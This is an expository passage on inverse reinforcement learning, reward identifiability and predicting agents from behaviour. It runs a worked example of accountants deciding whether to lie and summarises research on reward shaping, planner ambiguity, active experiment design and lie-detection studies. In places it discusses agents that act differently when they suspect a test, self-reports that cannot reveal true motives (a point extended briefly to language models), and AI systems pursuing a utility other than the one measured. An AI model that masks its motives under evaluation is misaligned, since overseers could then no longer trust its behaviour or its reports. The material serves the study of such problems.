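To turn Anna's reward function into Beth's, set Φ(trusted) to −4/γ and Φ to 0 everywhere else. Anna's reward for telling the truth becomes 4 + γ(−4/γ) = 0, and her reward for being trusted becomes 0 − (−4/γ) = 4/γ. A lie leads to distrust, where Φ is 0, so it still earns 1. These are Beth's rewards, so by the theorem we cannot tell the two women apart from any record from this office.

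Now suppose the office changes, and colleagues distrust anyone who reports a disappointing figure as much as they distrust a liar. Anna still tells the truth 95% of the time. For Beth, d is now −1, because telling the truth no longer gains her more trust than lying, and lying still earns her the bonus. She therefore tells the truth 27% of the time. If a flattering lie wins trust, her d falls to −5 and she tells the truth less than 1% of the time.

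The same construction connects honesty with fear of the fine. If the fine arrives one step after the lie, a penalty of 4 for lying and a penalty of 4/γ for being fined differ only by potential shaping, as long as every lie leads to a fine.

If Beth discounts heavily, with a γ of 0.5, her reward for being trusted would have to be 8 to produce the same choices. An observer who doesn't know how patient she is therefore can't tell from her choices whether that reward is 8 or 4.44.

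Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly treat the agent as short-sighted, as though every later situation had the same value. Such a method would attribute the whole difference between telling the truth and lying to the immediate reward. It would therefore infer that both women value the truth, which is true only of Anna.

### Harmless and harmful shaping

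Potential shaping began as a way to help machines learn. Engineers often add small rewards for progress towards a goal, and they need to know which additions leave the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that it is safe to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the situation that actually follows. Over a sequence of steps, each potential that the agent gains on entering a situation cancels against the one she loses on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting situation survives, and nothing she does can change that. The cancellation doesn't depend on which situations follow which actions, so it works under all dynamics. They also showed that, apart from multiplying every reward by the same positive number, no other change is safe in every environment. (Multiplication is safe for an agent who always picks the best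 action. A noisy agent with doubled rewards makes fewer mistakes.)

Shaping is safe under all dynamics, but Anna and Beth act differently once the dynamics change because Beth's rewards contain an average calculated under the old dynamics. A third accountant, Carol, has shaped rewards with no such average, so she will act like Anna in any office. She gets 4 for telling the truth, loses 4 whenever her action leads to trust, and gets 4/γ for being trusted. In the original office, the gain and loss for telling the truth cancel, and she behaves like the other two. When the truth starts to bring distrust, she no longer loses the 4, so telling the truth is worth 4 to her, as it is to Anna. If a lie wins trust, she loses 4 at once and later gets the equivalent of 4 back, so the trust adds nothing.

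Carol's deduction depends on whether trust follows. In Beth's reward function, the same deduction is part of a fixed number, the 0 she gets for telling the truth, so it remains when trust no longer follows. This problem also arises in machine learning. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says that algorithms have difficulty telling a true reward from one that the training environment has shaped, and that the shaped reward may stop producing the best behaviour when the dynamics change.

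One solution is to assume more about the reward. Economists often use an *anchor action*, an action in each situation whose reward they take as known. In a classic model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, at a known cost. Kang shows that the observer can then work out V for every situation, and then every other reward. He calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which preferences over actions the model can represent. That is fair for predictions in the same environment. For Anna and Beth, however, an anchor would have to include the reward for being trusted, because only one action is available in that situation. Setting that reward to 0 means treating every such accountant as an Anna, so the prediction for the changed office is only as good as the reason for choosing 0.

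Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning takes another route and tries to learn which part of the reward is shaping. By Kang's account this succeeds only if four conditions all hold:

- the reward depends only on the situation;
- each action has a single certain result;
- the situations are connected richly enough, and the data cover them;
- the training reaches its exact optimum.

If any one of them fails, the ambiguity returns, and the first already fails for Anna.

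### How the data and the use of the reward matter

The evidence so far has consisted of choices. Other kinds of evidence leave different things about the reward undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what unlimited data of each kind would determine about the reward. Their reward functions can depend on the next situation as well as on the present one and the action, which adds an ambiguity. Suppose telling the truth leads to trust half the time. One person gets 4 whenever they tell the truth, and another gets 8 for telling it, but only when trust follows. Both expect 4 from telling the truth, so they behave alike. The table gives some of the paper's results. A *history* is a sequence of situations and actions.

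| Unlimited data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices under the noisy choice model | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible next situations with the average unchanged |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting situation, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
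| Noisy comparisons of parts of histories | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Anna and Beth both prefer telling the truth and being trusted to lying and being distrusted, and by the same amount, so comparing these whole histories can't distinguish them. Comparing the parts can. If asked to choose between telling the truth with nothing to follow and being trusted without having said anything, Anna prefers the first and Beth the second. Nobody can observe that choice in the office, where truth and trust always come together, so the observer has to ask them and needs sincere answers.

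The last row of the table also depends heavily on the form of the noise. If a person picks one option over another 73% of the time, the logistic formula gives a reward difference of 1 between them. A person who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of her preferences, so perfect comparisons can reveal less than noisy ones. If real mistakes don't follow the logistic pattern, the differences the formula gives will be wrong.

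Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what someone wants to do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues count data as sufficient for a purpose if any two reward functions that fit the data equally well also give the same result for that purpose. If the purpose is to find the best behaviour in the same environment, potential shaping and most of the other ambiguities they list don't matter. The main exception is the ambiguity left by perfect comparisons. We can know that a woman prefers a bonus to nothing, and nothing to a fine, without knowing whether she would risk a 10% chance of the fine to get the bonus.

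The results are much worse when the reward is used in a different environment. If the chance of trust drops from 50% to 10%, the person who gets 8 for telling the truth when trust follows has her expected reward for the truth fall from 4 to 0.8. That is less than the bonus, and she now tells the truth 45% of the time. The person who gets 4 regardless still tells the truth 95% of the time. Other rewards that average 4 at even odds can produce any result. For example, if the truth earns 21.5 when trust follows and −13.5 when it doesn't, the expected reward is 4 at even odds and −10 when trust has a 10% chance.

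Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever the dynamics have changed, any expected reward for the action can be produced by some reward function that fits the old data perfectly. The proof allows rewards of any size, and they have to be enormous when the change in the dynamics is small. To reach −10 when the chance of trust drops only from 50% to 49%, the two rewards have to be 704 and −696. An observer who thinks such rewards are absurd can still make useful predictions for small changes, but that belief doesn't come from the data. The result also requires rewards that depend on the next situation. If they depend only on the present situation and the action, this ambiguity disappears, but the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

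Skalse and colleagues also considered combining several kinds of data. Two sources together reveal more than either alone if each rules out rewards the other allows, but in a single environment most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities about the reward. Observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments reveals more, and Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

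### When nobody knows how rational she is

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns her reward into choices. People do not follow the noisy choice model exactly, and some of their mistakes are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who must also infer how the agent chooses. They call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a *planner*, which includes all of the agent's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

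Any reward function will do. Whatever reward someone proposes, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, if only one that produces this behaviour no matter what the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three especially simple pairs. Applied to an accountant who always tells the truth, they are:

- a rational agent, who gets a reward of 1 for doing what the accountant does and 0 for anything else, and who always takes the action with the highest reward;
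- an agent with no reward at all, whose planner simply produces the accountant's behaviour;
- an anti-rational agent, who gets −1 for doing what the accountant does and always takes the action with the lowest reward.

An anti-rational agent who wants to lie, but always does the opposite of what she wants, behaves exactly like a rational agent who wants to avoid lying. The behaviour fits both explanations, although the first sounds absurd. More generally, if a planner and a reward function fit someone's behaviour, reversing both gives another pair that fits equally well.

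Suppose the accountant gives falsehood a weight of −4 and the bonus a weight of 1, so d is 3. Her opposite gives falsehood a weight of 4 and the bonus a weight of −1, so d is −3, but she tends to choose the option with the lower reward. Both tell the truth 95% of the time, or 88% if the bonus doubles. They also agree in every other changed case, because reversing both the weights and the planner leaves every choice probability unchanged. Watching the accountant in new environments therefore cannot distinguish her from her opposite, although the same method can distinguish Anna from Beth.

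This ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants to predict what she will do, but it matters to anyone who wants to help her. A friend who thinks she values honesty would support her refusals, while one who thinks she is anti-rational would try to free her to lie. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a machine in the friend's position. Whatever the machine does, under some possible reward function it falls short of the best behaviour by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

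The observer needs to know how likely the behaviour is if the person values honesty. That depends on how likely people who value honesty are to act honestly, which is a fact about planners. The observer therefore cannot calculate this probability without some prior belief about planners.

#### Does simplicity help?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and a reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, so no pair that fits can have a much shorter description than the behaviour itself. A short instruction turns a description of the behaviour into each of the three odd pairs, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing a planner and a reward function also takes only a short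 instruction, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

These results hold for programming languages in which such instructions are short. One could invent a language that names the true pair with a single character, which would make that pair the simplest, but choosing that language would require knowing which pair is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the odd ones, and they support it by argument. A sensible account has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different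 explanations of the same behaviour. Describing a person's wants separately from her mistakes therefore requires many decisions that her behaviour alone doesn't settle.

This conjecture is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. If people's choices come from wants and plans, the shortest program for their behaviour may already contain both, and a sensible account would then need to add very little to it. Nobody has shown that it does, and the brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. Even if the shortest program does contain both, the problem of the opposite pair remains. A program that searches for the lowest number is as short as one that searches for the highest, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the accountant who values honesty over the one who longs to lie.

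#### Modest assumptions about people

The better reply is to assume a little about people, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend. They note that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they include a view of what counts as acting reasonably.

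Suppose the accountant would rather have more money than less, and the same planner connects all her wants to her choices. If she lies more often when the bonus grows, we can rule out two explanations. An anti-rational accountant would behave this way only if she disliked money, and an accountant with no reward wouldn't want money at all. The planner must therefore favour better options. If it has the logistic form, we can vary the bonus to infer the total strength of her reasons against lying, as before, but not how that strength divides among honesty, reputation and fear.

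The assumption can also fail. People who pursue money competently may still act against their own wishes elsewhere, as many do when they try to give up smoking. Suppose the accountant usually lies when the bonus is payable the same day, but a week in advance she asks a colleague to file the report for her. This is hard to explain as noise around constant weights, but easy to explain if she gives too much weight to immediate rewards. She wants to be truthful, knows she will be tempted and arranges to avoid the temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer such biases together with a person's preferences. They also cite a project that starts from the noisy choice model and adjusts the planner to fit systematic errors.

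Even here the observer has to decide which choice shows what she wants. Most of us would trust the decision she makes a week ahead. Someone else might say that she is too anxious in advance and sees clearly on the day. The two views predict the same behaviour, so observing more of her choices won't settle the disagreement. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would be extremely hard to derive the right view from a general theory, for instance that apparent biases were efficient in the environment in which humans evolved. They add that this would assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

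### Known aims and unknown beliefs

Even if the observer knows what the agent wants and knows that the agent pursues it rationally, the agent's behaviour in a new environment can still be uncertain, because it also depends on what she believes causes what.

Suppose an accountant cares only about her colleagues' good opinion, with a weight of 4. She knows that every liar in her office has paid a fine and lost their colleagues' respect. She may believe that colleagues despise the lie itself, or that they despise only people who have been fined. Both beliefs fit her past choices and everything that has happened in the office. But if the regulator abolishes the fine, she tells the truth 95% of the time under the first belief and 27% under the second.

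Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this problem for AI systems. They assume that the observer sees the outcomes of each possible action in the original environment, including the system's *utility*, the quantity it tries to maximise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system always takes the action it expects to be best. Its beliefs about what each action brings about in the original environment are exactly right, a condition they call *grounding*. But the observer can't see the system's model of how the outcomes come about.

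Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, called 0 and 1. Its utility is 1 if the patient gets well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure also influences the disease, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. The system then treats patients who take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The table shows the share of patients who get well.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
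|---|---|---|
| Original patients | 40% | 60% |
| Original patients with good blood pressure who get well, as a share of all patients | 20% | 40% |
| With the second drug, under one possible model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under another possible model | 80% | 40% |

Both models match the original data exactly, but the system would choose treatment 1 under the first and treatment 0 under the second. Both remain possible because nobody has seen how the 60% of patients whose blood pressure was poor respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. Anywhere from none to all of them might get well, so the total share who recover could be from 20% to 80% with treatment 0 and from 40% to 100% with treatment 1. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

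Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* in the new environment if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one. When there are only two actions, the two are equivalent. With three treatments, an observer might rule out a dangerous one without knowing which of the others the system will choose, and that may be enough for safety.

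An observer can rule out an action exactly when the worst possible result of some other action is better than the best possible result of this one. When the change fixes one variable, here blood pressure, at a value z, and the observer knows nothing else about the patient, the condition for ruling out action d\* is

P(well and z, under d) > P(well and z, under d\*) + 1 − P(z, under d\*)

for some other action d. On the left are the patients who had the value z anyway and got well with d. The right-hand side adds everyone whose response to d\* at that value is unknown, as if they would all get well. In the example with d as treatment 1 and d\* as treatment 0, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition fails. It would hold if 90% of the original patients had good blood pressure, and 80% of all patients had it and got well with treatment 1, compared with 30%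 for treatment 0. Treatment 1 would then cure at least 80% and treatment 0 at most 40%. Whenever the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that fit all the data and disagree about whether d\* is best.

So the observer can predict more when the new environment resembles what was already common in the old one. If the system learns that something has changed but not how, they prove that she can't rule out any action, however much data she has. She can narrow the possibilities by knowing about causes or by seeing the system in more environments. For example, an observer who knew that colleagues despise the lie and not the fine could predict the accountant's choices.

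The observer needs to have seen what follows from each action, which is hard when the person being observed almost never lies. The results also assume that the system has exact beliefs about the original environment and always makes the choice it considers best. Bellot and colleagues relax both assumptions, and relaxing either one makes the predictions less certain. In the medical example, if the system's beliefs are exact, it considers treatment 1 at most 40 percentage points less effective than treatment 0. If the believed probabilities can be a distance of up to 0.1 from the true ones, that limit rises to 55 points.

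They also consider a system that pursues a different utility from the one the observer measures. If nothing is known about how the two are related, the observer cannot rule out any behaviour in the new environment. Suppose instead that a patient who is well by the measured utility has at least a 90% chance of being well by the system's utility. Treatment 1 could then be up to 64 percentage points worse than treatment 0 by the system's utility, compared with 40 when the two utilities are the same.

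## Choosing situations and questions that separate the reasons

An observer who can choose which situations the accountant faces can learn far more than one who only watches her at her usual work. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an ambiguity about a reward *representational* if no experiment could remove it. For example, adding 5 to every reward or doubling every reward doesn't change the choices of an agent who always picks the best action. An ambiguity is *experimental* if it remains only because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. Our doubt about whether the accountant values honesty or fears the fine is experimental, because the two motives lead to different choices once the fine is gone.

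Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y, which lies on the way. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, then y must also be attractive, and the experimenter can use the distances to estimate roughly how attractive it is.

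### What complete control could achieve

Amin and Singh describe how an experimenter could measure an agent's whole reward function if she can set the dynamics however she likes and the reward depends only on the agent's situation. She first offers the agent choices between pairs of situations to find the best and the worst. Then, for every other situation, she offers a choice between staying in it and taking a gamble between the best and the worst.

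Suppose the accountant's possible results are a fine, nothing and a bonus, worth −4, 0 and 1 to her. She can have nothing for certain, or a gamble that brings the fine with probability α and the bonus otherwise. She declines the gamble when α is 0.5, where it is worth −1.5, and when α is 0.25, where it is worth −0.25. She accepts when α is 0.125, where it is worth 0.375. So the gamble breaks even at some α between 0.125 and 0.25 (the exact value is 0.2). Each further choice halves the range, so ten choices in all find the break-even point to within about a thousandth.

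The experimenter can run these searches for all the situations at once in the same environment. The number of environments she needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of n/ε, where n is the number of situations and ε is the error she will accept.

To measure how much the accountant minds being despised, the experimenter would have to make her colleagues despise her with probability α, whatever she had done, and nobody has that much control over an office. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who has to choose from a limited set of environments. They suggest picking the environment that will rule out the most reward functions in the worst case, observing the agent there, and repeating. They prove that this rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan.

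They tested the rule on simulated mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10 to the agent, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes picked by the rule, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

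An experimenter can also keep the surroundings the same and change what is on offer. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides the reward into a part that the person brings to every task, such as her moral principles, and a known part that belongs to the task. By varying the known part, the experimenter can measure the other part to any desired precision. For the accountant, the known part is the bonus. The weights in each of the four candidates add up to 4, so all four predict that in the observed case she lies half the time when the bonus is worth 4 to her. If the experimenter removes the fine, the bonus needed to make her lie half the time drops by the weight on the fine. It stays at 4 under candidates A (honesty) and B (reputation), but falls to 3 under D (the mixture) and 0 under C (punishment).

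Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in an order the observer can't control. A machine proposes what the person would do, and she corrects it only when its proposal is clearly worse than what she would choose. They prove that the number of corrections is limited, however many tasks there are. If the same task keeps coming back, the machine soon stops making mistakes, but it learns nothing about how to handle other tasks.

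### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can determine a reward up to a constant, but their condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an equivalent condition that a computer can check easily. The formula that gives the reward in terms of the choices and V must produce the same reward in both environments, because the person wants the same things in both:

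log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

The observer knows everything here except V₁ and V₂. Ten situations with 3 actions each give 30 equations in 20 unknowns. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the choices, so at most 19 of the equations can be independent. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the number of independent equations reaches its maximum, which is always one less than twice the number of situations.

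The number of independent equations depends only on the dynamics and the discount factors, so the observer can work it out before watching anyone. If the second environment is a copy of the first, there are 10. Rolland and colleagues tried 100 random examples with 18 situations and 5 actions, and all reached the maximum of 35. Real environments rarely differ in so many ways. For instance, if the regulator abolishes the fine, most of what happens in the office stays the same.

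A change in patience can sometimes separate two reasons as a second environment would. Suppose Anna values telling the truth and Beth values the trust that follows. With a discount factor of 0.9, both tell the truth 95% of the time. If the factor falls to 0.5, being trusted later is worth only half as much to Beth as being trusted now, and she tells the truth 77% of the time, while Anna's rate stays the same. An observer can't easily make people less patient, but could get a similar effect by delaying the consequences, for example by keeping the report from colleagues for a year.

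Some parts of a reward stay hidden no matter how many environments we observe. Suppose the accountant is happier when the economy is booming, but nothing she does affects the economy. This preference never influences her choices, so they give no evidence of it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the complete reward is never identifiable when the situation includes a variable that no action affects.

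The observer may not need the complete reward to predict what someone will do. Rolland and colleagues show that observing someone in two environments is enough to predict their behaviour in a third if watching them there would not narrow down the reward any further. In one example, a simulated company decides how much to invest, and its productivity changes independently of those decisions. Two versions of this model gave 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to determine the reward. A reward that fitted both versions still predicted the company's choices in a third version where productivity was far less stable. When the researchers also specified that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover the whole reward.

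The accountant's reward is also a weighted sum of known features, and d takes these values in the observed case and the three changed cases:

- observed case: wh + wr + wp − 1
- penalty removed: wh + wr − 1
- lie undiscoverable: wh − 1
- harmful truth: wh − wr − wc

We can work out the value of each line from how often she tells the truth over many choices. The difference between the first two lines is wp, and the difference between the second and third is wr. The third line gives wh, and the last line then gives wc. If she tells the truth 95%, 88% and 73% of the time in the first three cases, the values are 3, 2 and 1, so she must be candidate D, with weights of 2 on honesty, 1 on reputation and 1 on the fine. This assumes, as before, that the bonus is worth 1 to her.

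### How much one choice tells the observer

An observer who will see only one or two choices needs to know which case to try first. Tests are usually compared by their *expected information*, the average reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. Four equally likely candidate reasons leave 2 bits of uncertainty. A choice between truth and lying can provide at most 1 bit, and only if two of the reasons predict truth with certainty and the other two predict lying with certainty.

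If someone tells the truth with probability p, the uncertainty about what she will do is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information is H of the average probability minus the average of H over the candidates. The subtraction removes the uncertainty due to noise in her choices, which would remain even if the observer knew her reasons.

When the penalty is removed, the four candidates tell the truth with probabilities 0.953, 0.953, 0.269 and 0.881. The average is 0.764, and H(0.764) is 0.789. The separate values of H are 0.275, 0.275, 0.840 and 0.527, with an average of 0.479. The difference is about 0.31 bits. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

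| Case | Expected information in bits |
|---|---|
| Observed case | 0 |
| Penalty removed | 0.31 |
| Lie undiscoverable | 0.29 |
| Harmful truth, wc known to be 2 | 0.42 |
| Harmful truth, wc known to be 6 | 0.05 |
| Harmful truth, wc equally likely to be 2 or 6 | 0.19 |

The accountant's record leaves wc open. If 2 and 6 are equally likely, the harmful truth is the worst of the three tests, although it looks like the best if the observer assumes that wc is 2. Its figure of 0.19 is even lower than the average of 0.42 and 0.05, because a lie could now mean either that the accountant doesn't care much about honesty or that she does but hates the harm even more.

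This mistake can make a test look decisive when it isn't. Suppose the accountant is honest and wc is really 6, so she lies to save her colleague's job 88% of the time. An observer who doesn't know wc but assumes it is 2 will respond to the lie by cutting the probability that she is honest from 25% to 4%. An observer who allows for both values will cut it only to 15%.

The best test also changes as the evidence comes in. Removing the penalty can't distinguish honesty from concern for reputation, because both predict a 95% chance of refusal. Once only these two candidates remain, another choice without the penalty would tell the observer nothing, while a choice in which the lie could not be discovered would give her 0.41 bits of information.

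### Letting the evidence choose the next test

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea over many rounds. The observer has a fixed set of environments and can ask the person to act in any of them. In a warm-up phase, she goes through them in turn until her estimate of the weights is reliable. After that, she picks the environment that would add the most information. An environment is informative if a small change in the weights would noticeably change the best behaviour there, especially if earlier rounds have revealed little about those weights.

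The warm-up is needed because what is informative depends on the weights, which the observer doesn't know yet. Someone who started with a wc of 2 would choose the harmful truth for the wrong reason, as we have just seen.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the person follows the noisy choice model, and that the observer knows how noisy her choices are. If the noise level is wrong, the guarantee still holds with an extra error. After the warm-up, the guarantee limits how much worse a machine would do with the learned reward than with the true one, in whichever available environment is worst for it. Apart from slowly growing factors, this limit shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The limit depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on how many environments there are. Adding fifty offices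 that all work the same way would lengthen the warm-up but not slow the learning after it. In an environment outside the set, parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal may cause a further error, which more demonstrations can't reduce.

The researchers tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals. An observer who skipped the warm-up and always picked the most informative maze did as well after 20 demonstrations as one who went through the mazes in turn did after 100. The full method spent a third of its demonstrations on the warm-up and caught up with the version without one after about 60. So the fivefold reduction in demonstrations comes from a version that the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers think their warm-up is longer than necessary.

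In another experiment, they trained on ten environments that differed from one another to varying degrees, then looked at the worst result in 1,000 new ones. The shortfall was 0.126 without the warm-up, 0.136 with it, 0.196 when the observer took the environments in turn, and 0.244 when it used only one. When all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, how the observer chose among them made little difference.

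The method often picked mazes in which the person couldn't reach any of the goals. She then wandered at random, which showed that she didn't prefer any of the squares she could reach. A case with little at stake can also help separate the accountant's possible reasons for telling the truth. If a lie can't be traced and earns no bonus, an accountant who cares only about her reputation or the fine has no reason to prefer either figure, so she tells the truth half the time, while an honest accountant still tells it 98% of the time.

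### How a test can mislead

These calculations assume that the observer knows which features a test changes. Suppose the company stops its audits, so that false reports no longer lead to fines and colleagues no longer find out about them. If the accountant now lies, an observer who thinks only the fine has gone will raise the probability of candidate C, fear of the fine, from 25% to 77%. The correct figure is 41%, and candidate B, concern for reputation, is just as likely.

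Changing the two features separately solves this problem. The company can drop the fine but keep publishing its audit results, or keep the fine but have the regulator collect it confidentially. Under candidate B, the accountant tells the truth 95% of the time with published audits and no fine, and 27% of the time with a confidential fine. Under candidate C, the percentages are reversed. If she lies only when both the fine and the publicity are removed, either one alone may be enough to stop her, and a weighted sum may be the wrong model of her choices.

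She may also suspect a test. Suppose an investigator tells her that nobody can trace the report, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that this is a trap, with the usual fine and disgrace if she lies. Then r and p are both 0.5, and someone who cares only about her reputation or the fine tells the truth 73% of the time, compared with 27% if she believes the investigator. The expected information falls from 0.29 bits to 0.05. If the observer overlooks her suspicion, one truthful report will raise the probability of honesty from 25% to 43% instead of 29%.

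Suspicion is hard to detect because people who suspect they could be traced tell the truth even if they would otherwise lie. One sign of it is that the accountant tells the truth when the investigator only promises that nobody can trace her, but lies when she can check this for herself, for example because she holds the only copy of the figures. The laboratory tests of lying rely on this kind of check. It also helps to use changes that happen anyway, such as a new law, and to ask her afterwards what she thought would happen if she lied.

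A change in the rules can also change her reasons. The calculations in this section hold the weights fixed, and Amin and colleagues likewise assume that what a person brings to every task is fixed. But suppose the accountant is honest, with a wh of 4, and she concludes from the end of the fine that false reports are not very serious. If wh drops to 1, d is 0 and she lies half the time, so she now looks like someone who was only afraid of the fine.

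Bringing the fine back may show which explanation is right. If she was afraid of the fine, she will go back to telling the truth 95% of the time. If she never cared about the fine but has come to take falsehood less seriously, she will keep lying half the time. The test fails if bringing back the fine also restores her old view of false reports. The observer then needs the fine to be removed for a reason unrelated to how serious false reports are, such as a drafting error in the law that happens to exempt her company.

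### Asking for reasons

It might be simpler to ask the accountant why she refuses. In robotics, verbal instructions have helped to separate rewards that fit the same behaviour. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) taught a robot arm to carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A user demonstrates a route and adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot describes the scene with 19 numbers, and a language model marks the ones that matter for the instruction. Training penalises the reward model if its score changes when only an unmarked number changes.

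The marks improved performance by up to 15% over a reward model that received the instruction but no marks, and reduced the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of up to 4.7. A stricter version that deleted all the unmarked numbers did poorly when the language model made mistakes, because it deleted information the robot needed.

Some instructions are too vague to use directly. If the user says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstrated route with the shortest one to infer what the user was avoiding. In a test with six preferences, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Of the numbers it marked, 53% mattered with the original vague instructions, 71% with its clarified versions, and 79% when the instructions were clear from the start.

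In these simulations, the researchers wrote the instructions from the true preferences, so an instruction could be vague but never false.

A robot can also decide what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people keep a feature steady when they pay attention to it. If a user keeps a mug upright in every demonstration but varies its distance from a laptop widely, the user may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the mug to think about it. The robot compares the variation in each feature with simulations in which the demonstrator did or didn't attend to that feature. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

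In simulations, this recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random. Merker and colleagues then tested it with twelve people and a real robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations after no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. The order varied between people so that practice would not favour one method. On a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst route to the best, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when people heard the feature, but got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when they watched the robot.

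Much of this advantage came from the program giving the new demonstrations more weight as evidence about the feature the person had heard about. Without this weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when people had heard the feature. When the program applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming a feature also made people less consistent about the features the robot hadn't mentioned. They did not find the task any easier, and only five of the twelve preferred this method.

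Merker and colleagues told the participants which goals to care about and reminded them before each condition, so nobody had a reason to hide anything. Their method also requires features that vary, so it could infer little from the accountant's record.

The accountant's answer to a question is also a choice, and the same weights can explain it. Suppose her employer asks whether she refused the bonus out of honesty or to protect her reputation. Under candidate A, "honesty" is the true answer, and a false one would lower her reward by 4, so the formula gives a 98% chance that she says "honesty". Under candidate B, she doesn't mind giving a false answer, but admitting that she was thinking of her reputation would damage it, which would also lower her reward by 4. The formula again gives a 98% chance that she says "honesty", so her answer provides no evidence about which candidate is right.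 A language model's account of its own reasons raises a similar problem.

If the employer can make the answers truly anonymous, someone who cares only about her reputation no longer gains anything by saying "honesty". She gives each answer half the time, so an answer of "honesty" now favours candidate A over B by about two to one. Unflattering answers can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the employer asks openly whether her reason was honesty or fear of the fine, and admitting fear brings no penalty. The chance that she admits fear is about 1.8% under candidates A and B and 50% under C, so an admission favours C over each of the others by about 28 to one.

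The observer can more safely ask about things that don't reflect on her character. She has less reason to mislead anyone about whether she had heard that the fine was gone, or whether she expected her colleagues to see the report. Her answers can also reveal a feature the observer had left off the list, such as habit.

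## What experiments on lying have found

Economists have tried several of these changes on volunteers. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced the most common method in 2013. Each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns an amount that depends on the report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the experimenter knows how often each number should come up. If 600 people roll and 180 report a five, about 80 or more are probably lying, because only about 100 should have rolled a five.

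*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled data from 90 studies that used this method or a similar one, such as a private coin toss. The data cover 270,616 reports by 44,390 people in 47 countries. About half were students, and the rest included children, bankers and nuns. On a scale where 0 means that people earned as much as an honest group would and 1 means that everyone claimed the highest payment, the average was 0.234. People therefore gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die pays its number in dollars, honest people earn $3.50 on average, people who care only about money earn $6, and the pooled average corresponds to about $4.09.

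This average doesn't reveal how many people lied, because a few big lies and many small ones can give the same figure. In almost all the experiments with six outcomes, people reported the second-best outcome more than a sixth of the time, so some of them must have lied without claiming the highest payment.

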